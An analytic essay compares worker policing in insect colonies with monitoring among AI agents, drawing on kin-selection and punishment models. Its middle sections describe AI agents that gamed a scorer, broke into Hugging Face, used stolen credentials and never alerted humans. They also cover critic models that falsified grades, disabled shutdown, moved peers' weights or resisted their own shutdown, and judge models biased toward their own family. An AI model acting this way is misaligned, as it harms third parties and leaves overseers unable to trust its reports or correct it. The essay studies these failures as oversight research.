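Policing can reduce the number of workers' sons in two ways. Workers may destroy other workers' eggs, or the risk of losing eggs may reduce the benefit of laying so much that selection favours workers who do not try. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, call the second effect acquiescence.

To see how much acquiescence matters, one needs to know how many workers would lay if nobody policed. A laying worker gains sons, but she does little work, so the colony rears fewer young. As more workers lay, they compete for the same places in the brood and the gain to each one shrinks. Ratnieks and Wenseleers give the point of balance for a large colony, where r is the relatedness between workers, as

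share of workers laying = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

When a queen has one, two or ten mates, the relatedness among her workers (r) is 0.75, 0.5 or 0.3, and the formula predicts that 14%, 33% or 54% of workers will lay eggs. In honeybee colonies with a queen, the actual share is between 0.01% and 0.1%, which is too low for relatedness alone to explain.

Workers stop policing (destroying each other's eggs) when their colony loses its queen, and in honeybees about 40% of them then lay. Ratnieks and Wenseleers consider this close to the predicted 54%, but the agreement depends on the model. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) derives a separate formula for queenless colonies, which gives 70% if productivity falls in proportion to the number of laying workers. The formula gives 40% only if the first workers to lay do much more damage, with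 each 1% of workers that start laying reducing the colony's output by about 3.5%.

The comparison between species is more convincing than either number. Among nine wasp species and the honeybee, fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where policing destroyed more worker-laid eggs. In colonies with a queen, species with more closely related workers policed less and had more egg-laying workers, though Hamilton's rule seems at first to predict fewer. In queenless colonies, where nobody polices, fewer workers laid eggs in species with more closely related workers.

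The effects of deterrence and egg removal can be roughly separated in honeybees. The share of workers that lay eggs falls from 40% without a queen to 0.1% or less with one, at least a 400-fold drop. Workers lay about 7% of male eggs but produce only 0.1% of adult males, so egg removal reduces their share about 70-fold. On these figures, deterrence has a larger effect than removal. But the queen and her brood also give off chemicals that keep workers' ovaries inactive, so the lack of policing is not the only difference between a queenless colony and a normal one. In the illustrative model, removal slows the growth of existing defectors, while deterrence lowers leakage.

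How effective must policing be before laying stops paying altogether? Let S be the survival of a worker's egg relative to a queen's, n the number of workers (not mates), q the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays, and R the relatedness between sisters. The first worker to lay replaces a fraction S/q of the queen's sons with her own and lowers the colony's output by 1/n. In the model by Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, she loses by it if

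S < (1 + 4R)q/n

For a honeybee colony with n = 35,000, q = 25 and R = 0.3, the limit is about 0.16%, so workers must destroy more than 99.8% of worker-laid eggs. For a hornet colony with n = 400, q = 2.5 and R = 0.67, destroying 97.7% is enough. Deterrence is harder in the larger colony because one idle worker in 35,000 barely affects it. Honeybees remove about 99% of worker-laid eggs, which is slightly too few to deter every worker, and a few still lay.

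The deterrence usually works through selection over generations, not through fear of being caught. A worker whose egg is eaten is unharmed and can lay another, but gradually fewer workers try. Some ants punish the offender directly. When a high-ranking *Dinoponera quadriceps* worker challenges the breeding female, low-ranking workers take turns pinning the challenger down for up to several days, and she loses her rank and any chance of breeding.

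### Killing that does not deter

Female larvae face a similar temptation, because a larva does better for her own genes by becoming a queen than a worker. By a similar calculation, more than half of honeybee larvae should become queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01% do, because the adult workers control the food and give most larvae too little to become queens.

In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, adults cannot control which larvae become queens, because queens are no larger than workers and every larva grows up in a sealed cell with enough food to become either. The predicted share of queens is 20%, and the observed share is 21% to 22%. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and the workers kill the rest within days of their emergence.

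*Melipona* workers kill nearly all of the surplus queens, yet as many larvae become queens as would without policing. This is probably because all queens develop in identical cells and face the same risk of being killed. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks measure policing by how much worse offenders fare than legitimate breeders, and in *Melipona* the two fare the same. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, normal queens develop in large cells and the cheats are dwarf queens from worker cells. Dwarfs make up 86% of the queens reared but head only 22% of colonies, and only 0.6% of the females in worker cells become queens.

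### How small gains in productivity can outweigh kinship

Olejarz and colleagues challenge the idea that the number of mates a queen has determines whether policing evolves. They calculated how a gene for policing would spread through a population, using two quantities that change with the fraction of workers that police: the share of males that are the queen's sons and the number of young the colony produces.

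If policing has exactly no effect on productivity, the traditional result holds. The gene for policing fails when queens mate once, is neutral when they mate twice and spreads when they mate three times. But the harms and benefits of policing are very unlikely to balance exactly. Police use energy, destroy potential offspring and may eat some of the queen's eggs by mistake. They may also clear away weaker eggs and make it less worthwhile for other workers to lay.

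Even a tiny effect on colony productivity can determine whether a gene for worker policing spreads. In one example, the queen's sons make up 99% of males when half the workers police and 100% when all of them do. With a singly mated queen, the gene spreads if policing raises productivity by 0.1% when half the workers police and by 0.31% when all do. In a similar example with three mates, it fails to spread if policing lowers productivity by 0.1% when a third of the workers police and by 0.21% when half do. A field study of a wasp colony could not easily detect differences this small.

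Kinship could matter more than these examples suggest, because in them almost all the males are the queen's sons once half the workers police. If policing by half the workers made only 75% of the males the sons of a singly mated queen, and productivity rose steadily with the number of police, the same condition would require a total productivity gain of about 7%, compared with 0.25% in the original example.

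For small changes in the amount of policing, Olejarz and colleagues derive a simpler condition. Let R now be the colony's productivity, P the queen's share of the males and n the number of mates again. If slightly more policing changes them by ΔR and ΔP, selection favours the increase when

ΔR/ΔP > (2 − n)R / [2(2 + n + nP)]

When R is 1 and P is close to 1, policing can spread under a queen with one mate only if each extra percentage point of queen's sons comes with a productivity gain of about 0.13%. With two mates, any gain is enough. With ten, policing can spread even if each point reduces the colony's output by up to 0.18%. The number of mates here determines only how much productivity policing has to add or how much it can lose.

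The model also separates two conditions that the simple threshold combines, namely whether policing can spread when few workers do it and whether a population in which every worker polices can resist workers who do not. Depending on how productivity changes with the number of police, policing may be unable to start but stable once it is universal, or it may spread and then settle at a mixture of police and non-police. In the first case, policing must pass a tipping point before it can spread.

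*The hidden cost of altruistic policing* (2016) identifies a further obstacle. Workers who police are less likely to lay eggs, so when policing is rare, they give up sons of their own while most other workers go on laying. Only the police bear this loss, and the simple comparison of nephews with brothers leaves it out.

### The reply from kin selection

Ratnieks included productivity in his 1988 model, as Olejarz and colleagues acknowledge, and found that policing could evolve in singly mated species if it made the colony more efficient. Ratnieks and colleagues repeated the point in 2001 to explain policing in the hornet. They expected egg-laying by workers to reduce a colony's productivity more than policing does, so the real threshold for policing would usually be below two mates per queen.

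The known losses in productivity from worker laying are large. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues cite three wasp species in which queenless colonies with laying workers were only 50%, 74% and 75% as productive as same-sized colonies with a queen. These losses of 25% to 50% include any other effects of the queen's death, but they are far larger than the fractions of a percent that can change the model's outcome.

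Olejarz and colleagues object that this makes the theory too easy to defend, because researchers count policing as support for kinship in a multiply mated species but attribute it to efficiency in a singly mated one. The objection is fair for any single species but weaker against the comparison of 90 species, because efficiency alone gives no obvious reason for workers' sons to be a hundred times rarer where workers are more related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons.

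The two camps also disagree about method. Olejarz and colleagues argue that inclusive fitness requires each individual to make a separate, additive contribution to the fitness of others, a condition real colonies do not meet. They also argue that the early models of policing did not use inclusive fitness. Ratnieks and Wenseleers respond to a different objection, that coercion makes kin selection redundant. They argue that coercion changes the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule but does not invalidate it, and that kinship still affects who gains by coercing.

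In the Olejarz group's earlier, related model of worker sterility, single mating had no consistent effect. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* reworked that model under a wider range of assumptions, using the group's own population-genetic approach, and found strong support for the idea that single mating favours altruistic sterility. The exceptions included cases where a sterile worker harms the colony or deprives other workers of sons. This suggests that the exact method and kin selection conflict less than the Olejarz group thinks, but it does not refute the policing model, which concerns a different gene.

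The evidence best fits a mixed account of policing. Relatedness affects how likely policing is and helps explain differences between species, but workers can also evolve to police close relatives if egg-laying by workers damages the colony enough. If that is right, policing can occur even when cooperators and defectors are closely related, and may be absent when they are not.

### Ways around the police

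Strong policing also gives an advantage to workers that can avoid it. Workers of two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Some bumblebee workers kill their mother, who does much of the policing in their species. Kinship seems to affect how often wasp workers kill their queen. In the breeding season, 3% of colonies had no queen in two *Vespula* species whose queens mate multiple times, compared with 50% in six *Dolichovespula* species whose queens mostly mate once. Ratnieks and colleagues doubt that deaths from old age explain the gap, since *Vespula* colonies last longer. Hornets are again an exception to the kinship pattern, with 14% of colonies lacking a queen.

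In "anarchistic" honeybee colonies, workers lay eggs despite the presence of a healthy queen, and many of the eggs survive. The queens mate with as many males as other honeybee queens do, so the other workers are still less related to the anarchists' sons (about 0.15) than to the queen's (0.25), and have the same reason to eat the anarchists' eggs as workers in any other hive. The eggs survive because they escape detection, possibly by chemically resembling the queen's, as Ratnieks and Wenseleers suggest. Being unusually quick to lay is not enough for a worker's eggs to survive, because other honeybee workers that are quick to lay still lose their eggs to policing.

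Policing by egg-eating depends on workers being able to tell the queen's eggs from other workers' eggs, probably by a chemical mark from the queen. The mark works like a signature in the Byzantine generals problem, where the loyal generals can tolerate any number of traitors if nobody can forge a signature. Anarchist workers seem to have inherited the ability to forge the mark. Once their eggs survive, workers are no longer deterred from laying, and about half of them would lay according to the formula for an unpoliced colony. Few would then be left to find food, which is presumably one reason anarchy has not spread widely among honeybees.

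### The Cape honeybee clone

Unusually, worker Cape honeybees, a subspecies from the southern tip of Africa, can lay unfertilised eggs that become females. Each daughter is almost a genetic copy of her mother, so other workers are as closely related to her as to her mother and, on average, exactly as closely related as they will be to the queen's next daughter. Cape workers therefore have no kinship reason to prefer either egg, however often the queen has mated. Yet they police each other, which Ratnieks and colleagues take as a sign that policing makes the colony more productive. This is some of the clearest evidence for the efficiency explanation.

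One lineage of Cape honey bee workers has become parasitic. These workers enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, and lay eggs that hatch into more parasites. The hosts feed the brood, but the parasites do little work as adults, and the colony eventually collapses. The hosts leave the eggs in place, sometimes several to a cell, even though they are unrelated to the invaders and gain nothing from rearing them. Kinship and efficiency would both favour destroying every egg.

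The hosts fail to police the invaders because they do not recognise the eggs. Neither explanation of why workers police accounts for this failure, since both concern the benefit of policing, and the hosts would benefit greatly. The invaders' close relatedness to one another doesn't protect the colony either. Hamilton's rule would favour restraint in a colony made up only of the clone, because each worker that laid eggs instead of working would reduce the output of her own copies. But in a host colony the clone lives off the work of unrelated bees, and restraint would mostly benefit them. An AI agent that copied itself into a group of unrelated agents might be in a similar position.

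The Cape clone's lineage can survive the death of its host colony if some of the parasites reach another colony first. It can keep spreading this way as long as it finds new colonies faster than it destroys them. Anarchistic workers depend more on the survival of their own hive, because their sons have to be reared there.

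## Relatedness among copies of an AI model

A worker bee and her full sister have the same parents, are likely to behave alike, and both gain when the genes they share spread. Biologists can describe all three with a single number. Among AI agents, common origin, similar behavior and shared interests don't always occur together. Two agents can have a common origin but opposed goals, or behave alike although different companies built their models.

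### Common origin, correlated behaviour and shared goals

Agents have a common origin if they run on the same weights or on models from the same family, meaning models that one developer trained on similar text with similar methods.

Copies of the same AI model do not necessarily share a goal. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy to haggle over a used truck, every dollar that one agent gains for its client is lost by the other's client. Agents that run on unrelated models can also share a goal. If a shipping firm tells models from two rival developers to cut its fuel bill, each model's success advances the other's goal.

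Correlated behaviour means that agents respond in the same way to the same situation, whatever the reason. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure it by how far two models' mistakes overlap. Good models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. If each of two models answers 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the questions. The simplest form of the measure is

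κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 91% of the questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A value of zero means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model assigns to each answer.

In a comparison of 130 models, each with models of similar ability from other developers, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models from different developers can therefore behave in correlated ways, though they may well have learned from much of the same text.

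Hamilton's rule does not carry over easily to copies of an AI model. Relatedness (r) is measured relative to a random member of the population, so it is zero for every pair in a population that contains only copies of one model, even though their weights are identical. The rule also describes behaviour shaped by natural selection, whereas an AI agent that spares a copy of itself makes its weights more common only if this leads to more copies of the model running. Researchers have to observe whether agents favour their own kind, because r does not predict it.

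### How closeness could strengthen or weaken policing

Suppose 900 of a thousand agents are cooperators that all run on the same model. They will probably interpret a rule the same way and agree on which acts break it. If one of them would report a breach, most of the others would too. That makes joint enforcement easier, especially where agents have to agree on whom to block.

Now suppose the other 100 agents, the defectors, run on the same model. The reasoning a defector used to excuse its conduct may also convince the agent that is supposed to stop it. The enforcer might also want to protect the defector as a colleague. Relatedness could therefore weaken enforcement, but it does not rule it out, since hornet workers police close relatives.

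In the illustrative model, policing with a strength of 0.5 could withstand leakage of up to 4.5% a day. If leniency halved the strength to 0.25, the limit would fall to 0.25% a day, and the tipping point without leakage would drop from 60% defectors to 20%. A little leniency would do much less harm.

### The message board of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face involved a large group of closely related agents that could have policed one another. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack. In the security test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into software through one particular flaw and retrieve a string of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found and used an unsanctioned message board. Wijk and colleagues, at the research groups METR and Redwood Research, studied the board and about 1,300 transcripts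 that include the agents' written reasoning.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. They turned to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined it.

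According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating but believed the scorer would also check how they got it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

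The agents enforced rules of their own. They could place a hold on shared equipment, claim ownership of a job or veto a plan. One agent wanted to ask the owner of a private dataset for access by emailing from an account it had no permission to use, and it asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. An agent with the same name as the one that vetoed the email had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so the vetoing agent seems to have objected to manipulating a person but not to breaking into servers.

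At least one agent refused to take part after deciding from the messages that the activity was malicious. OpenAI also describes agents that "walked away", and says some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, which is the response closest to policing. Fewer than 54 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and not all of those necessarily refused. Other agents had doubts but carried on. One decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another paused over an unauthorised step until, within six minutes, a fellow agent told it to go ahead.

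Running on the same model did not prevent conflict either. One agent complained that another's programs kept blocking its job queue and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. The agents also had trouble identifying each other, since anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages, though one recipient seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

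The agents did not end the attack themselves. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time early on July 12, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Giving up a task for the group

Some agents sacrificed their own chances to help the others. The group recruited volunteers to test ideas that could end an agent's run or make it fail its task, often choosing agents with little of their computing budget left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay the test by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent apparently went through with it. In an earlier test, a volunteer said it would report back, and its transcript ends right after the experiment.

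Hamilton's rule suggests that the volunteers gave up their chances because they had little to lose, although their sacrifice looks like a worker bee giving up her own offspring for her sisters. Several believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag illegitimately. Their cost C was therefore close to zero, and rB > C holds for almost any positive relatedness r. Even an agent that had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance told itself that its prospects were probably near zero anyway. Sacrifices by agents that expected to succeed would be much better evidence that relatedness matters, particularly if those agents helped copies of their own model more than they helped other models.

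Helping peers also doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour. The investigators did not check these labels carefully. Still, agents commonly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

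### Why these agents may not be typical

The agents on the board were a small, self-selected fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and most had gone looking for a way around their task. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues explain that many tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw did not provide a way in. An agent with a feasible task would have had much less reason to join the board and might have been more willing to report the agents that did.

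Training may also have taught the agents to work together. OpenAI had trained its models to delegate work and communicate in some settings, and it believes the unauthorised messaging came from this training. An agent trained this way might treat a message from another agent as a legitimate instruction. The test also lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In a later evaluation, using the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

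The biggest gap in the evidence on relatedness is the lack of a comparison with a mixed group. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, so no one can tell whether agents running on different models would have reported the attack. The agents may have stayed silent because they shared dispositions, or just as easily because they shared a predicament and had no one obvious to tell.

The investigation had a similar problem with enforcers that resemble defectors. There was far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no case of it lying, but could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

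### Models that protect a peer from shutdown

Potter and colleagues tested such leniency in a 2026 experiment. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the design. A "critic" agent grades another agent's work or manages the server that holds that agent's weights. In the grading tasks, the work is poor enough that an honest grade would lead to the other agent's shutdown. The critic learns from a file, its instructions or a stored memory how well the two have worked together. A good peer has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1.

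The researchers recorded how often the critic falsified the grade, disabled the shutdown mechanism or moved the weights to another server. They also checked whether it followed the rules only when it believed someone was watching. DIGIT, a news site, reports that every model tested protected its peers in some way.

The replication covered five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. In most scenarios, critics again gave good peers more protection than bad ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

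In a version with four models, the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. It found no significant difference in how much the critics protected the two. The three kinds of peer also differ in their history with the critic, but not in whether they run on the same model. The experiment therefore seems to measure loyalty to a good colleague rather than to kin. Such loyalty could still weaken policing among agents that have worked well together for a long time.

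Larger models were generally less protective in the one family tested for size, Qwen3.5, though the rate did not fall steadily. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The replication also followed a small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The sum of the rates of the four kinds of misconduct hardly changed (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%). But the rate of moving a peer's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, so a developer who tested only for moving weights would have thought the training was working.

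A peer can also change how an agent treats its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang), four models faced shutdown decisions with and without a peer in the scenario. Mentioning a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. The four models fell into three types: those that overrode the shutdown strategically, those that refused on principle and those that complied fully.

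Open refusal is less dangerous than a false grade, because an operator can see a refusal and give the job to another monitor, while a false grade looks like a successful inspection. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes declined the task because they considered shutting down the peer unethical.

### Were the models playing a part?

A sceptic could argue that the models were only acting out a story. DIGIT notes that Potter and colleagues set their experiment in a fake company called OpenBrain. The scenario includes a trusted colleague, a threat to that colleague and the means of rescue. If a model was trained on human writing, its training data will have included many similar stories. *I'm sorry HAL I can't say that* (2026), a commentary on a Duke University website, suggests that models may have absorbed human instincts about loyalty and survival from human writing. It also offers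 the explanation that models trained to avoid causing harm may treat deleting a working AI partner as harm.

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a reporter that the prompt did not mention protecting peers, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). This suggests the models were not following an instruction, but the scenario could still have suggested the behavior to them. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, so confusion is not a good explanation for that model's behavior. However, a character in a story would also have a justification, and the equal treatment of human employees fits imitation of human loyalty rather well.

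Role-play would not make the behaviour harmless, because a model with access to real servers that moves another model's weights when the story seems to call for it has still moved them. The possibility of role-play gives more reason to doubt the measured rates. A scenario built around a doomed peer may bring out loyalty that models rarely show when monitoring thousands of routine actions. The replication measured how often models protect peers, but not why. Giving monitors the same decision with and without the dramatic details would be one way to find out.

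The July incident is harder to explain as fiction because the agents attacked a real company. But they knew they were taking a test, and many seem to have treated the outside world as part of it.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

A monitor can be lenient without being loyal to the model it monitors. For example, companies often use one model to grade another's output, and the grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

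Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor models that make similar mistakes to their own, using nine judges, 39 other models and 8,707 difficult questions. The models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how far its mistakes overlapped with the judge's. The judges then marked the written answers as correct or incorrect without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

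Across all nine judges, the average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. This is partly because better models get higher marks and also resemble good judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was still significant for each. They did not show that similarity causes the higher marks, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

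A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers because of family bias or because they are the best available. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separate these explanations by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. They collected 9,312 verdicts on pairs of answers from four model families. Gemma's answers won 54.3% of the support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three judges, a bias of 8.4 percentage points. The bias was 7.6 points for Qwen and Yi and 3.4 for Llama. Adjusting for human opinions of the answers did not reduce the effect.

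Much of the bias may come from familiarity. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges, word for word, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Answer order, which has nothing to do with kinship, was a larger problem for the same judges, who picked a different winner in 55% of cases when the two answers were swapped.

Newer models also prefer their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. Every model favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.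 Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 positions, whereas it should have increased the bias if they had been trying to help their own kind.

Other studies have found less family bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference in the three families it tested, including Qwen. The bias probably depends on the task and model versions, so an operator would have to measure it for the monitors in use.

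These judges all rated the quality of answers, which is different from deciding whether an agent broke a rule. Awuni and colleagues found an average bias of 6.7 percentage points. If that bias carried over to policing and made it 7% weaker, the highest leakage the illustrative model could withstand would fall from 4.5% to about 3.8% a day. Such a small loss would matter mainly to a population already near its limit. Deliberate protection of peers, or the near-total silence of July 2026, would be far more serious.

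Using monitors from another model family should reduce family bias, and Ansari and colleagues recommend mixed panels for grading medical answers. But models from different developers may still judge alike, because capable models increasingly make the same mistakes whoever built them. An operator choosing monitors would do better to compare the models' errors directly, ideally on examples of the rule-breaking they are supposed to catch. Monitors that differ more may also disagree more often about what the rule forbids, which would make it harder for them to act together.

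## The cost of monitoring and who pays it

Even an unbiased monitor has to watch others with time and computing power it could have used for its own work. The illustrative model leaves this out, so its cooperators lose nothing by policing. When policing does take resources away from their own work, each cooperator has a reason to let the others do it.

### Frank's model of mutual policing

In 1995 the biologist Steven Frank proposed a model in which members of a group compete for a shared resource and can also pay to suppress one another's competition. Let z be how selfishly an individual competes and v the effort it puts into policing. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, restates the model. If selfishness itself costs nothing, an individual's fitness is

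w = (1 − cv) × [v̄ + (1 − v̄)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − v̄)z̄]

where z̄ and v̄ are the group's averages and c is the cost of policing. The first factor is the vigour an individual has left after paying for its policing. The second is its share of the resource. Members receive a fraction v̄ in equal portions and win the rest in proportion to their selfishness. The third is the group's output, which falls as unpoliced selfishness rises.

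Suppose at first that nobody polices and that one individual becomes slightly more selfish. Its relatives tend to carry the same trait, so the group's average rises by r times as much, where r is the individual's relatedness to the whole group, including itself. For each unit of extra selfishness, its share grows by the proportion (1 − r)/z and the group's output shrinks by the proportion r/(1 − z). These balance at

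z = 1 − r

If relatedness is 0.25, selfishness settles at 0.75 and destroys three quarters of what the group could produce. If relatedness is 0.9, selfishness destroys a tenth.

Now suppose that c is 0.2 and that an individual starts policing at a tenth of full effort, which costs it 2% of its vigour. In the group with a relatedness of 0.25, average policing rises to 0.025 and output goes from 0.25 to about 0.269. That is a gain of 7.5%, so the trait spreads. In the group with a relatedness of 0.9, output goes from 0.9 to 0.909, a gain of only 1%, and the trait dies out. In general, policing can spread from nothing if

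c < 1 − r

Close relatives may evolve less policing because they already restrain themselves, so policing would prevent little damage. The wasp and bee models give a similar result for a different reason, which is that a worker that eats an egg mainly replaces one male with another.

Frank's result depends on multiplying the three factors. A 2% loss of vigour lowers fitness by 0.018 when output is 0.9 but by only 0.005 when it is 0.25, so policing reduces fitness less as the group's output falls. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, dropped this assumption and found that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness. One can see why by subtracting a fixed amount of fitness, c, for each unit of policing. Policing then spreads only if r(1 − r) > c. With c at 0.2, relatedness must be between about 0.28 and 0.72, and with c above 0.25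 policing never spreads. When relatedness is low, too little of the benefit goes to relatives, and when it is high, there is too little selfishness to suppress.

El Mouden and colleagues also questioned whether policing can restore everything that selfishness destroys. If it can't, full policing does not evolve. They found that large groups and competition between relatives disfavor policing, and that a population can maintain policing more easily than it can acquire it. The last point helps developers, who can start a population of AI agents with policing already in place. The effect of group size is less encouraging, because companies now run many agents together.

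Group members need not share the cost equally. Frank (1996) found that small differences in strength can lead to large differences in how much individuals police. Stronger individuals often put all their surplus into policing while weaker ones contribute nothing, because policing costs the strong relatively less. An operator could copy this by giving a few agents a larger budget and leaving the monitoring to them, though defectors would then know which agents to disable first.

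### Second-order free riding

Suppose ten agents share a machine from which defectors are taking processing time. Any agent can spend two units of effort on policing and recover five units, which all ten share equally. Its own share is half a unit, so it is 1.5 units worse off, while the other nine each gain half a unit without any effort. If all ten police, each gains 5 − 2, or 3 units. But if one of them stops while the other nine continue, it gains 4.5. Each agent therefore does best by stopping, but if they all stop, they gain nothing.

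An agent that follows the rule but leaves enforcement to others is a second-order free rider. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), punishment may spread at first if punishers gain more from it than they lose, but it cannot become more than modestly common, because cooperators who never punish can exploit those who do.

Second-order free riding can spread even when it brings no advantage. If nobody defects, there is no one to punish, and a member who would never punish does as well as one who would. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) point out in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* that the number of non-punishers can then drift upward unnoticed until defectors can invade unpunished.

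### Punishing those who do not punish

Penalising agents that fail to police would keep them working if the penalty were larger than the 1.5 units an agent gains by stopping in the example above. But somebody has to impose the penalty, presumably at a loss to themselves, and the agents can leave that job to others too. As Henrich and Boyd note, adding another level of punishment only moves the problem to that level.

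*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows how punishment can sustain itself through what it calls moralistic strategies. A moralist punishes those who break the rule, those who fail to punish rule-breakers, and those who fail to punish the non-punishers. Once nearly everyone does this, nobody gains by stopping at any level. This assumes members can see who failed to punish, which is much harder than seeing who broke the rule. It also works only once the strategy is common, since a lone moralist would have to punish the whole group.

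The words "or anything else" in the title refer to a more serious problem, which is that punishment can sustain a rule even if the rule is useless. If an agent loses three units a day by performing a pointless ritual and five by skipping it, every agent does best to perform it, and to punish any agent that doesn't. A group of AI agents could sustain a rule against reporting breaches to the human operator in the same way, by punishing any agent that honestly reports one. Members who can leave would abandon a group whose rules made them worse off than they would be alone, but agents that an operator has assigned to a shared machine usually can't leave.

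### Waiting until enough others will join

An agent that confronts a defector alone bears all the losses from doing so and may achieve nothing. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who first find out how many others will join them. Groups of 18 form at random and last for 25 rounds on average. At the start, each punisher gives up some of its payoff to signal that it is willing to punish. If enough others signal too, the punishers cooperate and punish anyone who does not. Otherwise, they defect like everybody else and lose only what they gave up to signal.

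The total cost of punishing a defector also falls when more punishers act together. In the main version of the model, a lone punisher would bear 1.5 times the cost of cooperating. Four punishers would each bear about 0.09 times that cost, because a target can do little harm in return to several punishers. If the total cost did not fall with the number of punishers, they would have to be much more common before selection favoured them.

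The quorum deals with second-order free riding by making some punishers indispensable. If a group has exactly enough punishers, one that drops out ends the punishment and loses the benefits of the cooperation it sustained. A punisher still gains by dropping out when the group has more than enough. The population therefore settles at a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. Members who cooperate when they see a quorum but never punish can replace the ordinary non-punishers, but the number of punishers stays about the same.

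Groups of 18 that need only four members willing to punish achieve about two thirds of the gains that larger quorums can produce.

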